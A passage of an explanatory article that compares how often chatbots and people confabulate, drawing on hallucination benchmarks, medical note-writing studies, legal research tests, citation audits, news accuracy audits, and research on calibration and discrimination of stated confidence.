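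Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells both the detection program and a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its detector can also mistake a sound summary for a faulty one, which matters most for the best models. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of good summaries, a model that never made an error would still appear to fail on 2%.

### Prompts from ordinary use

Chatbot developers can see what their users ask, so they are in the best position to measure errors in normal use. OpenAI reported such figures for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, based on thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checked the answers. Aigazine gives these results:

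| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's rate per answer is about seven times its rate per claim because one answer contains many claims. For a user who acts on a whole answer, the relevant figure is the rate per answer, which is 5.8%, or about one answer in 17.

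The size of the improvement depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Aigazine reports roughly 30 to 40% fewer hallucinations. But GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, so measuring from GPT-5.1 makes the gain look larger. Compared with GPT-5, the share of answers with a major error fell by only about a fifth.

Models that answer without extended reasoning may do much worse. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, and concludes that roughly one response in ten could contain a hallucination. But 9.6% is the share of claims, so the share of responses with an error is probably higher, unless the errors are concentrated in a few responses.

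OpenAI's newest figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra* lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an "internal hallucination benchmark". (The match with Voss's 4.2% for a Google model is a coincidence.) If these were percentages of answers to ordinary prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have made major errors twice as often as the older GPT-5.2. More likely, the test uses harder prompts or counts errors differently.

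Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that on launch day Astra's published error rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, before both returned to their original values. OpenAI told her that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run. That variation is nearly as large as Astra's original rate. Still, Astra's rate was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the changed ones, so Astra is probably better than its predecessor on this test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that OpenAI had published "barely any details" about the test, such as how many questions it contains.

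### Which rates apply to ordinary use

| Task and model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style prompts, GPT-5.2 Thinking (Aigazine) | Answers with at least one major error | 5.8% |
| Summaries of supplied articles, Gemini 3 Pro (Vectara) | Summaries with unsupported content | 13.6% |
| Cited answers with search, Claude Opus 4.5 (Fan and colleagues) | Mostly claims with a faulty or unsupportive source | 30% |
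| Cited answers without search, Claude Opus 4.5 (Fan and colleagues) | Mostly claims with a faulty or unsupportive source | 60% |
| Impossible code requests, 17 open-weight models (Dasu and colleagues) | Responses with baseless code | 54% |

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT-style prompts come closest to ordinary use, because the other tests choose difficult questions. They are also the hardest to verify, because OpenAI chose the prompts and used a language model to mark the answers. A checker that relies on web search may miss errors about obscure subjects, where models invent the most. The true rate for everyday questions could be somewhat higher than 5.8% for that model, but it would have to be much higher to approach the rates in HalluHard.

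An average over all users also hides large differences between them. At a rate of 5.8%, someone who asks ten everyday questions a day would get an answer with a major error about every other day. A doctoral student looking for references on a narrow topic, or a lawyer looking for precedents, works in conditions much more like HalluHard's and can expect many of the citations to misdescribe their sources, even with web search on.

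## People and chatbots on the same task

Most studies that give people and chatbots the same writing task, marked by the same judges, come from medicine. When both worked from the same recording of a visit, doctors invented fewer details than the software. When the doctors had treated the patients themselves, some studies found that chatbots did as well or better. Outside medicine, AI tools have beaten lawyers on legal research questions, but people seem far less likely to invent references. Nobody appears to have published human scores for answering today's closed-book tests from memory.

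### Summaries by doctors who knew the patients

The best medical result for chatbots comes from an early study, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 summarized radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes, with examples of good summaries in the prompt. The study compared its summaries with existing ones, most of which doctors had written during routine care. Medical experts had condensed the patients' questions for a research dataset. Ten physicians judged 100 pairs for each kind of text without knowing which summary was whose. They preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and rated the rest as equal.

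The researchers also counted three kinds of false information. GPT-4 misread something ambiguous in 6% of samples, got a stated fact wrong in 2% and invented something in 5%. The experts' rates were 9%, 4% and 12%. In one case, a human expert's summary listed a urinary tract infection that the patient's notes didn't support, and the physician judging the pair of summaries assumed that the model had made it up.

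The 12% may be too high. Van Veen and colleagues defined a hallucination as new information that a reader could not infer from the input text. GPT-4 had only that text, but a radiologist who summarizes a scan has also seen the images, and a doctor in intensive care has seen the patient. If such a doctor added something true that the text left out, it would count as a hallucination. The study also gives no margin of error for these three rates.

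Williams and colleagues (2025) used a harder task in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A discharge summary tells the patient's next doctor what happened in the hospital, so its author has to combine many notes by different people. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, and the researchers compared it with the version by the patient's doctor. For each stay, two hospital doctors checked both versions against the full set of notes without knowing who had written which. They found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's summaries and 1.82 in the doctors'.

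| Errors per summary | Doctors | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Omissions, which aren't confabulations, account for about four fifths of the gap. The doctors did slightly worse on hallucinations, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They may also have known things nobody had written down, so some of the statements counted in their 0.31 may be true, as in the earlier study.

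A larger Dutch study found no difference in accuracy. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries by GPT-4o with those by doctors at a hospital in Groningen in April 2025. Eight clinicians, who did not know the source of each summary, gave both kinds a median of 5 out of 5 for correctness and reported no hallucinations in the model's summaries.

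But those clinicians saw only the summaries, not the patients' records. A reader can't tell from a summary alone whether the patient received the antibiotic it mentions. Confabulations are plausible by nature, so a test without the records will miss most of them. Even without the records, the clinicians trusted the doctors' summaries more. Both reviewers said they would rely on 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of GPT-4o's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'.

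Doctors were more accurate than a language model at writing the notes that emergency departments send with patients who move to a hospital ward. According to *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the doctors' notes received the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings, compared with 65% for the model's. Neither set of notes received a rating below 3 out of 5.

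### Notes from the same recording

AI scribes are programs that listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and write the medical note. They allow a fairer comparison because researchers can give a doctor and a program the same recording.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared notes written by doctors and by software for 97 real visits from October 2024. Five specialists, one for each branch of medicine in the study, wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts of visits they had not taken part in. Suki's AI scribe wrote notes from the same material. Two clinicians reviewed each pair with access to the recording, but without knowing which note was which. They reported hallucinations in 20% of the doctors' notes and 31% of the software's.

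If we treat the 388 reviews as independent, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points, so the doctors' advantage is probably real but could be small. The estimate also depends on only five doctors. Several researchers work for Suki, which gives them a reason to favor the software, but the result favored the doctors. The reviewers still preferred the software's notes overall, 47% to 39%, and separately rated them more thorough but less succinct.

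One in five of these doctors' notes contained something that a colleague considered made up, even though the doctors had the source in front of them, couldn't add anything from their own knowledge of the patient, and knew that someone would review their work. These conditions make the 20% one of the most useful human figures available.

Clinicians had a bigger lead in a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five primary care visits, with actors as patients. Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written the notes, scored the clinicians' notes higher in all five cases. Federal Practitioner adds that the clinicians' notes scored higher on all ten measures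 of quality, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination.

The recordings partly explain the size of the gap. It was largest for a visit about back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates. Software that mishears a sentence will write a wrong note even if it invents nothing, so the overall scores reflect mishearing more than invention. The scribes' scores are also averages over 11 products, so one of them may have been as good as the clinicians. The researchers couldn't rank the products because of their contracts with the vendors.

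*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller trial, compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes written by software and by clinicians. The software's notes scored higher on overall quality, averaging 37.06 points out of 40 to the clinicians' 34.6. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, averaging 4.83 out of 5 to the software's 4.67. The accuracy gap totals three points over all 18 notes, which is too little to mean much by itself, but it fits the pattern in the larger study by Palm and colleagues that software scribes tend to record more of the conversation and get a little more of it wrong.

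### Errors that remain after editing

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to correct the software's draft, so the errors that matter most are those the doctor misses. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested this with 100 admissions at New York University's hospitals. For each admission, they took two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by the patient's doctors and one produced by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. Junior doctors read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing its source.

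Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. In 64.5% of 200 ratings, they saw no difference in confabulation. They judged the human version freer of it in 26% and the model's in 9.5%. Yet the junior doctors had changed less of the model's text, about 32% compared with 45% of the doctor-written text. They may have left errors in the model's drafts because the drafts read well.

The software's design contributed to these errors. The models could take in only a limited amount of text, so the program gave them summaries of summaries, and events often ended up in the wrong order. Newer models accept much longer inputs and don't need this step. Small and colleagues have since worked with the software's maker to add links from each statement to the original note, which should make checking faster.

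All of these medical studies are dated as evidence about chatbots in late 2026. The models they name are from 2023 and 2024, and doctors take so long to review the notes that results tend to appear after newer models have replaced the ones tested. The human rates won't go out of date as quickly.

### Lawyers and legal research

Chatbots do better than lawyers at legal research, at least on questions with a definite answer. In a comparison published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI tools, lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialist legal AI tools answered about 200 questions on US law. The lawyers used their usual research databases but no generative AI. They scored 69% overall, and the AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored about 71% and ChatGPT about 80%.

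An answer can lose marks for accuracy without containing a confabulation, for example when a lawyer states the general rule but misses an exception. The overall score also depends on the quality of citations and the clarity of presentation. Vendors chose whether to take part, and some of the largest legal publishers did not, so the specialist tools tested may be better than average. Still, these lawyers were more likely than ChatGPT to give a wrong or incomplete answer to a research question.

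A randomized trial came closer to counting invented material. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six assignments to complete without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. Compared with students who worked without AI, those who used o1-preview handed in more invented material, and those who used Vincent AI handed in about the same amount. A tool that retrieves real cases can apparently bring the rate of invention in finished work down to the human level, although the students could remove errors before handing it in.

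No similar figure exists for practicing lawyers. Courts have only recently had a reason to look for nonexistent cases, so nobody knows how many filings cited them before 2023. Such filings were probably very rare, since lawyers normally copy citations from a database or another document and would have to make up a case deliberately.

### Summaries of research papers

People and chatbots both distort research, in somewhat different ways. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for summaries that make broader claims than the evidence supports, such as saying that a drug reduces pain when the paper reports only that it reduced pain in the patients of one trial. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models and compared some of them with human experts' summaries of the same medical papers.

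The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If experts overgeneralized in 10% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 35%. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking for an accurate summary made the problem worse. The human authors were specialists writing for other doctors, so a journalist or a student might not have done as well. Overgeneralizing is also a milder error than inventing a result, because it starts from a real finding.

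Scholars misreport papers fairly often too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined studies that checked whether cited papers support the statements they are cited for. About 17% of the statements weren't supported, and roughly half of those errors were serious. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered HalluHard's research questions with web search on, 23% of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them.

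The two figures are surprisingly close, and the conditions were harder for the chatbot. Scholars choose what to write about and can leave out whatever they can't support, while the chatbot had to answer someone else's questions, half of them about rarely cited papers. But 17% is the rate in published work, after co-authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to correct it, so the rate in first drafts is presumably higher.

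### References to works that do not exist

The difference is much greater for references to nonexistent works. People did produce these before chatbots. The best-known is "The art of writing a scientific article", a paper that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. Hundreds of papers cite it, apparently because their authors left the example in by mistake. That is carelessness, not an attempt to fill a gap in memory. Many other untraceable references are probably real works with garbled details.

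*GhostCite* (2026) checked 2.2 million references in more than 56,000 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It confirmed invalid or fabricated references in about 1% of the papers, or roughly 600. The number rose by about 80% in 2025 alone, when many authors were using chatbots.

A rate per reference is more useful for comparing people with chatbots. Even if each of those 600 papers had three bad references, less than 0.1% of all references would be bad. That includes references supplied by chatbots, so the rate for people working alone must have been lower, unless the automatic check missed many bad references. Researchers at leading conferences may also be more careful than others.

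Early chatbots made up references hundreds of times more often than people do. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two models write short papers with references. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%. Both models worked from memory, which no scholar would do. Web search removes most of this handicap. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for only 7% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. That count includes real works with a wrong detail, so the share of complete inventions must be lower, though it may still be well above the human rate.

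This supports Marcus's claim that people rarely make things up entirely. People copy references from somewhere, so they can misread a paper or never read it, but they hardly ever cite one that doesn't exist. A language model can produce a reference the same way it produces any other sentence.

### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, is the largest test of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common were serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

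Newspapers may look even worse. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Maier sent stories from 14 American newspapers to the sources named in them, who found errors in 61% of the stories. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl reported that factual errors alone affected 48% of American stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones.

These figures don't show that chatbots are more accurate than journalists. The people who checked the newspaper stories knew their own ages, job titles and what they had said, and they could report any mistake, however small. The broadcasters' journalists who checked the chatbots' answers counted only significant problems and usually had no inside knowledge of the event. News stories also tend to contain more facts than chatbots' answers. Suppose a story has 20 facts, an answer has eight, and errors are independent. An error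 in 48% of stories would mean about 3.2% of the facts are wrong, and an error in 20% of answers would mean about 2.8% are. On these assumptions, the chatbots' apparent lead nearly disappears, even before allowing for the stricter checking of the newspaper stories.

Chatbots also get most of their news from journalists. If a newspaper misstates someone's age, a chatbot that accurately repeats the article will repeat that error, and it may add errors of its own. Only the added errors matter to someone choosing between the article and a chatbot's account of it, and audits of newspapers can't measure them.

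### General knowledge

The best-known human baseline for factual questions is now five years old. It comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model tested answered 58% truthfully. Larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better.

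People clearly did better, but the researchers had partly chosen the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. A model that repeats a popular myth has usually learned it from its training text, so the test also measured something other than confabulation. The result is weak evidence about current models, because many of them were probably trained on the questions and on discussions of them.

SimpleQA has something close to a human baseline. To check the quality of the test, OpenAI had another trainer, who could use the web, answer 1,000 of the questions, and about 94% of these answers agreed with the key. The fair comparison is therefore with a chatbot that can search. Google's AI summaries, which take seconds to produce, were right on 91% of SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The two tests had different markers and samples, and some of the trainer's apparent mistakes were faults in the key.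 But when both can search, people and chatbots are similarly accurate on short factual questions.

No one appears to have published scores for people answering SimpleQA, PersonQA or AA-Omniscience from memory. Developers have little reason to collect them, because one person would know few of the answers. But the scores would show how often people guess when they don't know. If people left nearly all of those questions blank, as healthy people did with Schnider's invented names, their failure-to-abstain share would be far lower than that of most leading chatbots. The gap could be much smaller if they often wrote down something they half remembered. Testing a few hundred volunteers under the same scoring rules would be enough to measure it.

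### Answers that a person made up on request

One recent dataset does contain answers that a person made up on general subjects. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) asked a person without expert knowledge 212 questions on subjects such as programming, finance, medicine and history. The person had to answer from memory and write down whatever came to mind. Marín paired each invented answer with a correct one of similar length, about 56 words on average, to test programs that detect hallucinations.

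The inventions took three main forms. Answers about rules and procedures used the right vocabulary but got the facts wrong. One said that withdrawals from a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, are taxed at a flat 15%, but no such tax exists. Answers to technical questions had the expected structure but the wrong content. Asked about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with the same value, the person described a way of dividing work between computers. Answers about how something works borrowed a mechanism from a related subject. One explained the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct the folding of proteins.

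Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, then measured how similar each false answer was to the correct one. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar wording and subject matter. Depending on the software, the person's false answers averaged 0.72 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical, and Claude's averaged 0.86 to 0.96. A simple detector that picks whichever of two answers is closer to the question chose the correct answer over the person's false one 69 to 78% of the time and over Claude's 73 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

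The likeness supports Hinton's view that people and chatbots fill gaps in a similar way. But the dataset can't show how often people do it, because the participant wasn't allowed to answer "I don't know", so the rate of invention was close to 100% by design. The participant also knew that the task was to make something up, so the answers weren't sincere confabulations. With only one participant, some of the patterns may be personal habits.

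### Who made fewer errors

The table gives the main result of each comparison. It leaves out the newspaper audits and the studies of references, where people and chatbots did different tasks.

| Task | People | Chatbots | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical summaries (Van Veen and colleagues) | Inventions in 12% | Inventions in 5% | Chatbot, though the doctors may have known more |
| Discharge summaries (Williams and colleagues) | 0.31 hallucinations each | 0.23 hallucinations each | No clear difference |
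| Dutch discharge summaries (Mehri and colleagues) | Correctness 5 out of 5 | Correctness 5 out of 5 | No clear difference, without records to check |
| Edited hospital accounts (Small and colleagues) | Freer of confabulation in 26% of ratings | Freer in 9.5% | People |
| Notes from recordings (Palm and colleagues) | Hallucinations in 20% | Hallucinations in 31% | People |
| Notes from simulated visits (UW Medicine) | Higher quality in all five cases | Lower quality in all five cases | People |
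| Legal research (Vals AI) | Accuracy about 71% | Accuracy about 80% for ChatGPT | Chatbot |
| Summaries of medical papers (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Fewer broad claims | Nearly five times the odds | People |
| Common misconceptions, 2021 (Lin and colleagues) | 94% truthful | 58% truthful | People |
| SimpleQA with web search | About 94% right | 91% right | Nearly level |

The table mixes old and new models, and several rows measure more than confabulation, so counting wins would be a mistake. The row for notes from recordings deserves the most weight, because the doctors and the software had the same material and the reviewers could check it. The software's rate there was about one and a half times the doctors', a much smaller gap than for invented references and probably much smaller than most people would guess.

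Amodei's claim that chatbots confabulate less than people therefore holds for only some tasks. The results in law and on SimpleQA suggest that chatbots do best when a question has a short answer that they can look up. They do worse when they have to write a long text using only what is in one source. A doctor doing the same task can stop after writing down what the patient said.

### Whether chatbots' errors are more serious or stranger

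Reviewers in the study by Williams and colleagues rated the potential harm of the model's errors about the same as that of the doctors' errors. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average was 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm, and all but one of those eleven were omissions.

The model's summaries as a whole were more harmful because they contained more errors, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the doctors'. Both averages were below 1, the level at which reviewers expected distress or inconvenience to the patient. Multiplying the number of errors by their average harm gives about 3.9 points per summary for the model and 2.4 for the doctors.

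Other studies also found that the typical error is minor. The senior doctors in New York judged the human account freer of confabulation in 52 ratings, and in 43 of those they called the difference slight. Van Veen and colleagues found that the experts' summaries were somewhat more likely to cause harm than GPT-4's (14% against 12%). In the emergency notes, however, doctors had a higher average safety rating than the model, 4.50 out of 5 against 4.06. Overall, there is no good evidence that a chatbot's average medical error is worse than a doctor's, though its notes may contain more errors.

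It is harder to test whether chatbots make stranger errors than people do. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes "non-human errors" by an AI scribe at a Dutch cardiology clinic. The software turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. These errors fit Amodei's remark that chatbots err in more surprising ways, but they come from misheard words rather than gaps in knowledge, and a doctor would notice them at once. A line in another draft was much easier to overlook. It advised the patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologist's role.

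Inventions that sound right are probably the greater danger, and the difference between people and chatbots is less obvious in them. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which makes errors harder to catch. In Marín's dataset, the model's made-up answers were closer in wording to the truth than the person's. Even an expert can mistake a human invention for a machine's, as the physician did who blamed GPT-4 for the imaginary infection.

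People remember and repeat errors like Marcus's pet chicken and the Dutch plant care because they are odd. None of these studies asked judges to rate how strange an error was without knowing whether a person or software had made it. Researchers could run a blind test with the errors they have already collected by mixing the doctors' inventions with the software's and asking other doctors to guess the source of each.

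## Whether stated confidence warns of error, in people and in chatbots

An invented answer does less harm if the speaker sounds unsure of it. When researchers have asked for confidence ratings, people's ratings have warned of errors better than GPT-4's on ordinary general-knowledge questions, while some newer chatbots' ratings matched or beat people's on questions that people had to guess at. But users rarely ask for a rating. In the one study that measured how well the wording of chatbots' ordinary answers signals errors, it was a very poor guide to which answers were wrong.

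The complaint that chatbots don't notice when they confabulate combines two claims. One is that they express no more doubt when they are wrong than when they are right. The other is that nothing inside the model distinguishes an invention from a known fact. These need separate tests, because a model could have an internal signal of doubt without expressing it in its answer, which is all the user sees.

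### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose Carla and David each answer ten questions and get seven right. Carla says she is 70% sure of every answer, so she is well calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify her errors. David says 95% for his seven right answers and 60% for his three wrong ones. This separates them perfectly, but he is poorly calibrated because none of his 60% answers were right.

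| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| David | 95% | 60% | 21.5 points | 1.0 |

Carla is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 70% of her answers are right, but her ratings don't show which three are wrong. David is overconfident, with an average rating of 84.5%, but a listener who learns that he is wrong when he says "60%" can discard all three errors and keep every correct answer.

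The last two columns use common measures, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define as follows:

- Calibration error: group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. David's is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5 points.
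- Discrimination (AUC, the "area under the curve"): the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. There are 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. David's right answer has the higher rating in all of them, which gives 1. Carla's pairs are all ties, and a tie counts as half, which gives 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, and that a score with no discrimination can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

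Calibration is also much easier to repair. A rule that turned David's 95% into 100% and his 60% into 0% would make him perfectly calibrated, but no such rule can help Carla, who states the same confidence in every answer. Developers can rescale a model's confidence in a similar way without changing the model, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). So a new model can be better calibrated without being better at spotting its own errors.

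### Overconfidence and the feeling of knowing

People are overconfident in most domains, according to decades of research reviewed by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). Researchers commonly show this with general-knowledge questions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported in 1977 that people were wrong fairly often even about answers they considered practically certain. But people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and often underestimate them on easy ones, so a researcher can produce overconfidence or underconfidence by choosing the questions.

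People can also judge whether they know an answer they haven't yet remembered. In experiments that Joseph Hart published in 1965, people who couldn't recall an answer said whether they felt they knew it, and then tried to pick it out from several options. They succeeded more often when they had felt they knew it. This "feeling of knowing" is useful because it comes before any answer, when someone can still say "I don't know".

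But familiar words or numbers in a question can apparently make people feel they know an answer when they don't. Reder and Ritter had people practice arithmetic problems and then showed them the same numbers with a different operation, such as multiplication in place of addition. People were more inclined to think they could remember the answer, although they had never seen that problem. This effect may help explain why people resist invented names but go wrong about things they half know.

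Confidence is an even worse guide to error when people have false memories. In the September 11 study, people's confidence after ten years was about as uninformative as Carla's, and unlike her, they were also overconfident. Human doubt is therefore a fairly good warning of error when nothing comes to mind, but a bad one when people remember something false.

### People and chatbots rate their own answers

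Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, asked 87 Japanese speakers 60 questions about Japan's geography, culture, nature and history, and put the same questions to GPT-4 87 times. A third of the questions offered two possible answers, a third offered four, and a third were open-ended. After each answer, the people and the model rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

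| Question format | People: right | People: confidence | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four choices | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Open | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but people judged their own accuracy much better. Their average confidence was within four points of their score in every format, and it dropped sharply on the open questions, where they did worst. GPT-4's score fell by about ten points on the open questions, but its confidence fell by only two to four. It got 22% of them wrong, though its average confidence was 93%. People's confidence also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better, and more consistently across the three formats.

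The people volunteered through two of the researchers' social media accounts, so they may not be typical. GPT-4 was also an old model when the researchers collected its answers in December 2025, as OpenAI had released it in 2023.

Cash and colleagues compared people with several newer chatbots on five tasks. In the first two, both groups predicted the results of American football games and the winners of the Oscars, where neither could know the answer. On average, Google's Gemini predicted that it would get 6.13 of nine Oscars right, and it got exactly 6.13. Its predictions for single runs were off by 0.8 on average, but the overestimates and underestimates canceled out. People expected to get 4.29 right and got 3.65.

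The last two tasks were quizzes, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. One had 22 questions about popular culture, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. Most of the university answers were in records the public can't see. Each quiz had 110 human participants, and each chatbot took each quiz 100 times in early 2025. Both people and chatbots rated their confidence in every answer and estimated their total score before and after the quiz.

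| Quiz | Who | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular culture (22 questions) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| University (30 questions) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
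| | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Cash and colleagues conclude from the popular-culture quiz that people's confidence judgments on trivia are largely less accurate than chatbots'. The quiz is a weak test of this because people scored little better than chance. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 11 of 22 or 15 of 30 right, and people scored 11.5 and 15.5. Nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so we would expect an AUC near 0.5 even from people who judge their own knowledge perfectly.

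The remaining task, a drawing game, was fairer in this respect. People and chatbots looked at 20 quick sketches and said what each one showed. People recognized 12.4 of them and ChatGPT 12.5, and their AUCs, 0.79 and 0.76, did not clearly differ. When people know some of the answers, they can evidently tell fairly well which ones they know.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in the university quiz are a real example of Carla's pattern. It predicted its score to within half a point on average, but its AUC was 0.52, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the drawing game, Gemini 1.5 Flash resembled David but was more extreme. It recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14.4, yet its AUC was 0.74. That AUC is very uncertain because it rests on only about 28 correct guesses in 600.

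### Learning from the attempt

Someone who has just struggled through a quiz should be able to estimate their score better than before they started. Carnegie Mellon University's press release about this research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the human participants appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

The numbers are more mixed. In the drawing game, people lowered their average estimate from 13.1 to 12.9, about a third of the way to their real score of 12.4. On the university quiz, their estimate moved about halfway to their real score. On the popular-culture quiz, it moved in the wrong direction, and they ended up expecting to do worse than chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved on both quizzes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improved on the one it took, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates got slightly worse.

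ChatGPT and Gemini did behave as the press release described. Neither improved on any of the three tasks, and both became much more confident over the drawing game. ChatGPT predicted 13.2 correct guesses before the game and estimated 16.1 afterward. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of answering, such as how easily a word came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. That doesn't explain why the Claude models improved, unless their written answers gave them enough clues.

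These comparisons are between 110 different people and one program run 100 times. Some people are habitually underconfident and others overconfident, which raises the average human error even when the group as a whole is about right. Neither Cash and colleagues nor Yoshizawa and colleagues tested a model released in 2026, and no one appears to have repeated either comparison with one.

### What readers can tell from the wording

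A confidence rating helps only people who ask for one. Steyvers and colleagues tested what readers can learn from an ordinary answer. They had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, rather than asking the models how sure they were. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

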